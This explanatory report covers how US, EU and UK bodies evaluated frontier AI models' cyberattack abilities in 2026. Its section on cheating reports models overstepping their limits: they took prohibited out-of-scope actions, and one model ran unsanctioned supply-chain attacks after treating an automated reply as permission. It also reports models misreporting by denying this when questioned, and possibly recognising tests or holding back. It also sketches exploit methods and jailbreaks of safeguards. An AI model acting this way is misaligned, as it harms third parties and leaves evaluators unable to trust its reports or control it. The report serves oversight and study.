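# Government cybersecurity review of frontier AI models in the European Union and the United States, 2026

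## What is a government cybersecurity review of an AI model?

A government cybersecurity review of an AI model is a structured examination, by a public authority or on its behalf, of the harm the model could do to computer systems and what its developer has done to prevent it. Officials may test the model, read the developer's documents, or do both. They concentrate on frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models available when they are released. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build these models to write code and answer questions, and in 2026 the best of them became able to find and exploit software flaws with little human help.

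The United States and the European Union responded differently. The US system is largely voluntary and partly secret, although the government has once used export controls forcefully. The EU imposes binding duties by law but has little capacity of its own to test models.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is an input or program that uses the flaw, for instance to crash a machine or take it over. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day as long as the program's developers don't know about it.

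A vulnerability can exist without a usable exploit. FFmpeg, a library that nearly every large video service relies on, divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. The number 65,535 marks a block that belongs to no slice. If an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, one of them is also numbered 65,535, so the decoder treats an empty neighbouring block as part of the picture and writes data outside the memory reserved for it. Real videos have nowhere near that many slices, so the flaw went unnoticed for 16 years until Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic judged it less than critical in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), because an attacker gets only a few stray bytes to work with and would struggle to build an attack on them.

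In FreeBSD, an operating system, the same model found a flaw and did build an exploit for it. FreeBSD's file-sharing server copies data from the network into a space too small to hold it, and the excess spills into neighbouring memory. Spotting such a flaw is fairly routine, but exploiting this one is harder. Stanislav Fort explains in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the spill gives an attacker about 304 bytes, while the full attack needs more than 1,000. Mythos Preview split the attack across 15 separate requests and gained complete control of the machine.

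Attackers and defenders both have to read code closely, guess where it might fail and run it to check before they can write an exploit or a patch. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack software, and that the skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unaided. If they are right, a developer can't simply leave out the ability to attack software while making those improvements.

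Fuzzers, programs that feed software millions of random inputs to find ones that crash it, are a rough precedent. They helped attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now depend on them. Carlini and colleagues expect AI models to eventually favour defenders too, though they say attackers could gain first. Defenders have more to do, because a flaw stays dangerous until someone has confirmed it, written a patch and got users to install it.

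### Three jobs called "review"

Developers use safeguards to try to stop a model from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are refusals trained into the model. Others are classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor traffic and block suspicious requests. A jailbreak is a way to get around safeguards, for example by disguising a request. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of requests.

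The word "review" covers three easily confused tasks: measuring capability, testing safeguards, and checking that a developer has met its legal duties.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when someone tells it to attack and nothing restrains it. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government evaluator, tested Mythos Preview this way. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completely took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. Nobody was defending that network, and UK AISI says it can't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

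In safeguard testing, by contrast, testers attack the developer's defences to see how hard it is for an outsider to get the same help from the product on sale. According to Anthropic, UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, in a brief session. An external bounty programme had found none in more than 1,000 hours.

In a check of legal duties, officials determine whether the developer has done what the law requires, such as assessing risks and reporting them. In the EU, the AI Act imposes such duties on companies that provide the most capable models, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises those companies. Test results may inform this work, but officials can do much of it by reviewing documents. For example, they can find that a document is missing without running the model.

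A good result on one of these is weak evidence of a good result on the others. A model can be highly capable of cyberattacks even if nobody has broken its safeguards, and a developer can file every document on time for a model whose safeguards can be broken within hours.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The matter became urgent on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all of them without human steering. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they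 could find and fix their own flaws before attackers had similar models. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits to pay for the work. Fortune (2026) called the reaction an industrywide panic.

Anthropic was most worried about exploitation. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete attack. They gave this as a primary reason for the model's limited release.

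The worry rests partly on a test involving the web browser Firefox. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine. When Anthropic had it try to turn them into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview and counted 181 working exploits. The flaws were already fixed in Firefox's next version. They also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training left the model working overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

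Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. The bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them.

### How large was the advance?

Outsiders could check few of these claims when Anthropic made them, as Carlini and colleagues concede. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, and describing an unpatched one in public would help attackers. Anthropic had contractors examine 198 of the model's reports by hand, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. For some flaws that it couldn't yet describe, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a document. Anyone can later use a hash to confirm that Anthropic had written the document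 by April and hasn't changed it since, but not to judge whether the flaw matters.

Some people in the security field were unimpressed. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objected that Anthropic asked for trust when it should have released details. Garrity (2026), who has tracked the project's disclosures since April, noted that Anthropic published a ledger of its findings on 22 May but did not update it until the project was nearly five months old.

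Doubters most often cite curl, a data-transfer tool with more than twenty billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), says he received a Mythos report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His security team accepted one, of low severity, and found that three were false positives and the other was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing". But curl is one of the hardest places to find new vulnerabilities, because other AI tools had already prompted between two and three hundred bug fixes there in under a year. His result is therefore better evidence that those tools were good than that Mythos Preview was bad. He also warns that it comes from a single codebase.

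Fort's objection goes further. His company, AISLE, isolated the code relevant to flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small, cheap models. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (the fragments of text by which developers charge). Their results varied widely on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, and only one recovered the whole chain of reasoning. Fort later showed six models the patched FreeBSD code, and only one reliably recognised that it was safe.

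AISLE sells a competing system, and choosing the right piece of code in advance removes much of the work. Semgrep, also a vendor, reports in *Needles and haystacks* that when it gave other models an entire file, none found the vulnerability correctly. Giving them only the relevant function helped, but the results were still unreliable. Fort therefore has decent evidence that cheap models can recognise a flaw when shown the code that contains it. He has much less evidence that a cheap model could have replaced Mythos Preview, and he acknowledges that he did not show open models finding and weaponising the FreeBSD flaw from start to finish.

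Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is the most useful study on this question, mainly because it separates finding flaws from exploiting them. The research organisation combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 3 months ahead. Some early comparisons found the two models level, but several used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models were near the maximum score.

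The evidence on discovery is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of high and critical vulnerabilities on record in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. This doesn't prove that the model is better at finding flaws, because the $100 million in credits led many more people to start looking, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in discovery is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and ranks flaws better by severity.

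The sceptics have a fair case on discovering flaws but a poor one on exploiting them, and a flaw has to be exploited to become an attack. AISI found that models from two companies, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded its earlier estimates of how fast cyber capability was growing.

### One model, two products

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both are the same underlying model, as Axios also reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), but they have different safeguards.

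Fable 5 has classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. When a classifier flags a request or attempt, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The version of Mythos 5 that Glasswing partners received had the cyber safeguards lifted.

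A measurement of what Mythos 5 can do to a network therefore also applies to Fable 5 without its safeguards. A test of Fable 5's cyber safeguards does not apply to the partners' version of Mythos 5, which lacks them. Anyone who fully jailbreaks Fable 5 for cyber work effectively has Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledges that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale, and it began keeping 30 days of traffic on these models partly for that purpose.

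A government can treat Fable 5 as a safe product or as a dangerous model with safeguards. The choice soon had practical consequences when Anthropic suspended access to both models, in an episode centered on US export controls, and later restored it. By 6 October, Anthropic was offering qualifying security professionals three tiers of access to its most capable models, including a successor, Mythos 5.1.

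### The main steps and institutions

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it was already discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. The EU's AI Office, however, had not received full early access, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed to the press, according to Świeboda (2026) in *Preparedness can't wait*.

The US government then widened testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported new agreements between three developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and described them as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. In July, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), issued recommendations to national authorities, policymakers and defenders, and it intends to align them with a forthcoming Commission action plan.

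| Date in 2026 | Place | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | US | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits it to Project Glasswing |
| April | EU | The Commission confirms that the AI Office lacked full early access to the model |
| 5 May | US | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI; renegotiated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI continue |
| June | US | Executive Order 14409 introduces a classified threshold of cyber capability for frontier models |
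| 9 June | US | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| After 9 June | US | Anthropic suspends both models in the export-control episode, then restores them |
| 7 July | EU | ENISA publishes its first recommendations on frontier AI |
| 2 August | EU | The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act takes effect |

| Institution | Role |
|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Tests models before and after release, under agreements with developers |
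| National Security Agency, NSA (US) | Signals-intelligence agency whose director decides which models exceed the classified threshold |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (US) | Protects civilian federal systems and supports critical infrastructure |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (US) | Administers export controls and can tell a company that a named item now needs a licence |
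| AI Office (EU) | Supervises providers of general-purpose AI models for the European Commission |
| ENISA (EU) | Advises member states and EU policymakers on cybersecurity |
| UK AISI (United Kingdom) | Tests frontier models and publishes detailed cyber results, outside both the US and EU systems |

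## How do evaluators measure a model's ability to attack computer systems?

Evaluators give a model tasks, ranging from exam questions to breaking into a whole simulated company, and count how many it completes. More realistic tasks are better evidence about real attacks, but they take longer to build and run, so evaluators have fewer of them. UK AISI started in 2023 by probing models in chat. As models improved, AISI moved to self-contained hacking exercises and then to simulated attacks on networks.

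### Question sets and capture-the-flag exercises

Question sets are the least realistic method. An evaluator asks, for example, how a type of software flaw works and marks the answer against a key. The score measures only knowledge, and a model might explain a type of flaw perfectly but still fail to find one in a large program. AISI makes the same distinction in chemistry and biology, where experts with PhDs or similar experience average 48% and 38% on its questions, respectively. Models have far surpassed the experts in biology, but AISI considers knowledge "far from sufficient" to match the help a PhD researcher gives in a laboratory, so it also tests practical skills such as troubleshooting.

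In a capture-the-flag exercise, the evaluator hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately weakened system. The model has to find and exploit the weakness to read the flag. Scoring is easy because the model either returns the flag or doesn't. AISI groups its tasks into four levels of difficulty, from technical non-expert to expert, and averages several runs at each level. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks.

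CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has its own set of 285 difficult challenges from a platform developed by Arizona State University. In April 2026, CAISI used the set to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the challenges and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 46%. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32%, level with GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, although CAISI estimated the DeepSeek figure from a subset of the challenges. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI found that the best US model solved over 20% more cyber and software engineering tasks than DeepSeek V3.1.

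In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model knows that there is a weakness to find, which is an important advantage over a real attacker. Each exercise also tests a few skills in isolation, whereas a real attack on a company can require dozens of steps across many machines.

### Turning many tasks into one number

To track progress over time, AISI converts scores on its self-contained tasks into a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's success rates to estimate its time horizon at 80% reliability, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

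In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, which would multiply it by about 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, or growth of about 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI doesn't know whether their results are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI is uncertain partly because its tasks have become too easy. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Its true horizon could be a little over twelve hours or far longer, and AISI would get the same scores. AISI got usable estimates only by setting a low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task for each model. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps old and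 new models comparable, but the resulting estimates understate what the new ones can do.

The estimated doubling time looks fairly solid. AISI's estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it leaves out any one of the models before Mythos Preview. AISI also calculates 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research non-profit that measures software engineering more broadly. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus used a 50% success rate and a limit of two million tokens, so its horizons can't be compared directly with AISI's, but its growth rate is similar.

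CAISI combines tasks differently. It borrows item response theory from educational testing and treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities into ratings. Each extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 got 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

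CAISI concluded from these ratings that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 8 months behind the US frontier. That figure is not a measure of hacking ability, because cyber tasks make up only a fifth of the rating and the rest covers software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On cyber alone, the gap appears to be smaller. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and found in July 2026 that the lag had narrowed. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has since put it at 4 to 6 months based on AISI's reporting, as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

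### Flaws in real software

Testers can also use programs that people actually run. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerability, has to build an exploit for it, and earns credit for each stage it reaches. At the lowest stages, it gets the program to run the faulty code and crash. At higher stages, it can read and change memory that should be off limits, and at the highest, it can run any code on the target.

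CAISI (2026) and UK AISI used ExploitBench in a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% scored by GLM-5.2, which had been the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June. However, Kimi K3 never reached the top stage, which matters most to an attacker because it allows them to take over the target. The most capable models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. The two institutes also combined models' results into an overall cyber rating. Kimi K3's rating is less certain than the others because it is based only on ExploitBench.

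ExploitBench supplies the flaws, so it can't measure how well a model discovers them. FrontierCyber, a benchmark from the outside evaluator Irregular, includes some challenges that require the model to discover a new vulnerability and others that require it to exploit a known one in a realistic set-up. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that OpenAI model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra did better on easy, medium and hard challenges, and it found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some of them in widely used software. It still failed to solve most of the medium and hard challenges, and neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

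OpenAI ran similar tests. In one, GPT-6 Astra built an attack that, once a browser opened a file, escaped the protected area where browsers confine web pages and ran commands on the computer itself. In another, it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the "critical" threshold for cyber capability in the company's safety rules.

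Tests of discovery are realistic but hard to score. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real program, so when a model finds nothing, the tester can't be sure whether it missed something. Someone also has to check each flaw the model reports, and Stenberg's experience with curl shows how many reports can be wrong. Even a perfect score would cover only part of an attack, because the attacker would still have to reach a machine that runs the software and get from there to whatever they wanted.

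### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model can attempt a whole attack. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines on four connected networks. The model begins with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes runs in which the model operates as an agent, issuing a command, reading the result and choosing what to do next. The model has a standard set of security tools and can use up to 100 million tokens. When the record of its work grows too long for it to process, software condenses the record so the model can continue. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI groups into 9 milestones.

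| Model | Reported in 2026 | Result on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 steps on average, never finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Finished 3 of 10 attempts, 22 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | May | Finished 6 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | May | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| GLM-5.2 | July | 11 steps on average |
| Kimi K3 | July | Finished 1 of 10 attempts, 17 steps on average |

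A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during its development. AISI's May results came from a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview than the one it tested in April, so a capability estimate can go out of date even when the developer announces no new model.

Counting steps lets evaluators compare models that never finish the attack, but an average can hide the fact that a model sometimes does finish. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, about half the attack, but completed all of it once. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps in a joint evaluation by CAISI and AISI. By then, four publicly released closed-weight models, whose developers keep the underlying files private, had also finished the range.

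AISI's other early range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview failed it in April, getting stuck in the ordinary office part of the network before it reached the industrial part. The later checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

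AISI cautions that both ranges are small and have no defenders. "The Last Ones" also has no defensive tools, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and the builders deliberately included a route to the goal. A model that finishes it can attack a small, poorly defended company once it has access to the network.

### What can ten runs show?

Mythos Preview's result rose from 3 of 10 runs in April to 6 of 10 in May, but ten runs are too few to prove that the model had improved.

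If a model has a fixed chance of finishing the range on each attempt, finishing 3 of 10 attempts gives an exact 95% confidence interval for that chance of about 7% to 65%. The limits are set there because a model with a 7% chance would finish 3 or more of 10 attempts only about 2.5% of the time, and a model with a 65% chance would finish 3 or fewer about 2.5% of the time. For 6 of 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%. The two intervals overlap across most of their length, and a true success rate of 45%, for example, would fit both results.

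Overlapping intervals alone don't show whether the two versions differ in ability. Together, the versions finished 9 of 20 attempts. If they were equally good, one would lead by at least three through luck alone about 37% of the time. To detect a real increase in the completion rate from 30% to 60% with reasonable confidence, AISI would need 40 to 50 attempts with each version.

The later checkpoint may well be better, and it also finished "Cooling Tower", which the earlier one had not, providing separate evidence. But the comparison on "The Last Ones" adds little, as does any ranking of models whose results differ by only two or three successful attempts. gentic.news reported AISI's result for GPT-5.5 on this range as 2 of 10, while AISI gave 3 of 10 in May, but a difference of that size is not significant.

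Tests on ranges normally use small samples. In a later exercise comparing an old range with a new one, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times, an average of fewer than nine runs per model on each range.

### Choices that change the score

Evaluators make several decisions before a run begins, and each can change the result as much as a better model would.

AISI and CAISI normally switch off the safeguard classifiers on US models to measure ability alone, so people who use the public version should get less help than the scores suggest. Whether the safeguards were on or off hardly mattered for Kimi K3, because they did not stop it from attempting attacks.

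Test results also depend on the tools an agent can use. According to OpenAI, AISI gave agents live internet access in one set of tests so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute tightened that access and began monitoring runs in real time after agents had acted against real people outside the range. These changes make testing safer, but an agent without internet access may do worse than a criminal's agent that has it.

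The computing budget may have the largest effect. On "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have gone further with more. Different budgets also make scores from different institutions hard to compare. Mythos Preview scored 73% in AISI's tests and GPT-5.5 scored 71% in CAISI's, but AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens on its expert tasks, while CAISI allowed 1 million, counted by a weighted formula. The tasks also differed.

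The danger also depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Even at Kimi K3's observed rate of one in ten, the chance is about 65%. An attacker needs only one success, so the average success rate understates the danger whenever failed attempts have little consequence for the attacker.

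Results on "The Last Ones" may overstate what a model could do to a well-run company, mainly because the range has no defenders, so a model that fails can try again. On a real network, a clumsy attempt might alert a security team, who could then shut out the attacker, and the attacker might not get nine more tries.

### Zero Energy

AISI tried to fix some of these weaknesses with a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI worked with the security company SpecterOps on the range, and the NCSC helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, along with protections a careful company would use, such as encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that monitors each machine for attacks. Most importantly, AISI planted no route for the model to find. The model had to gain administrative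 control of the research section with no further guidance from AISI.

The Zero Energy range took five months to build. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs, and an infrastructure fault cut short one more, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

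GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. Its successful runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI saw the models form and test hypotheses and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen on earlier ranges.

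A small number of runs is enough here because chance can't plausibly explain the result. The exact confidence interval for 12 successes in 12 runs is about 74% to 100%, entirely above the interval for Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 runs on the much easier range.

The set-up is easier to criticise than the statistics. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without passwords, so they skipped much of the work of getting in from outside, as models also do on "The Last Ones". AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections, because it worked badly in the simulation, and had not installed the latest patches. The network had no real users and no cloud services, which most companies rely on. It had automated defences, but no person or AI responded to alarms.

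AISI will correct the error and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. It says the models can probably do more than it has reported, because they had no internet access during the runs, and better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

Haigh warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own. His reading seems fair, since the result is good evidence that a model no longer needs a planted route through a network,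 but doesn't show how the model would get in or whether a competent defender would notice.

### Leaked answers

Developers train models on large amounts of internet text. If that text includes a test's tasks or solutions, the model can score well by remembering them, a problem researchers call contamination. Public benchmarks are the most exposed, especially those based on known vulnerabilities, because people write about those vulnerabilities and publish the fixes.

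ExploitBench may already have this problem. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on the original benchmark but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The model may have memorized the original vulnerabilities, or the newer ones may be harder to exploit. Either way, the perfect score is a poor guide to how the model would handle a newly discovered flaw, which is the case defenders worry about.

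Evaluators can keep tasks private to make it less likely that models have already seen them. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro roughly level with US models that were two months old. On CAISI's tests, some of them private, it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, so it could not have picked them based on DeepSeek's scores. But the two benchmarks that CAISI describes as held out and uncontaminated cover programming and abstract reasoning. Its cyber challenges come from an existing platform, so some models may have seen them. Earlier exposure would tend to raise scores, so it can't explain V4 Pro's low score on those challenges.

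The NSA's benchmark for covered frontier models is classified, which should protect it from leaks but also prevents outsiders from checking its quality. A newly built range such as Zero Energy is a useful compromise, because no model can have memorised it and AISI can still publish how it works.

### Cheating, and models that recognise a test

A model can also pass a test by breaking the test's rules. AISI counts it as cheating when a model takes a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. Every model it checked tried to cheat at least sometimes on its cyber evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models often denied it when AISI questioned them afterwards. Evaluators who check only whether the model returned the flag could count cheating as success, so they need to read the record of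 what the model did.

In September, AISI tested this tendency by telling GPT-6 Astra to complete a cyber evaluation and watching whether it would attack targets outside the permitted area (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Other language models simulated the entire environment, including the internet, so the model could not affect a real system. AISI switched off the classifiers to see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened.

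In 29.2% of runs, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

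Unlike results from a range, these percentages measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. They are also weaker evidence that the attacks would work, because a language model generated the simulated systems' responses.

AISI's main worry about the result is that GPT-6 Astra may have realised it was in a simulation. This could have led it to attack more freely because nothing was real, or to behave better because it suspected that someone was watching. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 29.2%. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI thinks the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

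If an evaluator tells a model to attack a system and it succeeds, it matters less whether the model recognised the test, because it has the ability either way. Failures are harder to interpret. A model that recognised the test could hold back on purpose, and its low score would look the same as a lack of skill.

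## What does the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test?

A government can test a model before release only if the developer provides it. In the United States, developers give their models to CAISI, which measures what the models can do in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and looks for security holes in the products built on them. CAISI also tests Chinese models, which it can often download without needing permission.

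### Three names in three years

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the government set up after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that has worked on measurement for more than 120 years and does not regulate companies.

The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025. The Commerce Department complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. The centre kept testing models, according to Axios, though many expected it to give up safety work and help speed up AI instead.

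In late September 2026, an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and the centre became CAISSI. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that the order applies the new term to the same technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence. The new name therefore doesn't widen the centre's job. Its agreements and most of its published work predate the change and use "CAISI".

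NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's duties. The centre is industry's main government contact for testing, and it leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also checks foreign systems for backdoors and represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre, including the spread of AI through the US economy and competition with China.

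The office thus both promotes American AI and looks for its dangers. This gives it a motive to keep quiet about a US model's faults, though that isn't evidence that it has softened a finding.

### What the agreements allow

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. Each company's memorandum of understanding gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In return, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

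Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026, bringing the number of developers to five. It is unclear whether any others have signed since. By 5 May, CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect orders from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the renegotiation but did not specify which terms had changed.

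According to the announcement, developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also support work in classified settings, where testers can use secret information that they couldn't put into a company's ordinary systems.

The texts of the agreements are not public, which leaves some basic questions open:

| Subject | What NIST has announced | What remains unknown |
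|---|---|---|
| Timing | Access before and after release | How long before release CAISI gets a model |
| Versions | Developers frequently reduce or remove safeguards | Whether they have to when CAISI asks |
| Classified work | The agreements support it | Which models go through it |
| Feedback | CAISI's work supports voluntary improvements | Whether a developer has to answer a finding |
| Publication | No terms announced | Whether a developer can edit or veto a report |

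CAISI's testing depends heavily on how early it gets a model, because a new cyber range can take months to build. If it gets the model a few days before launch, it can run existing tests but can't design new ones for an ability that nobody expected.

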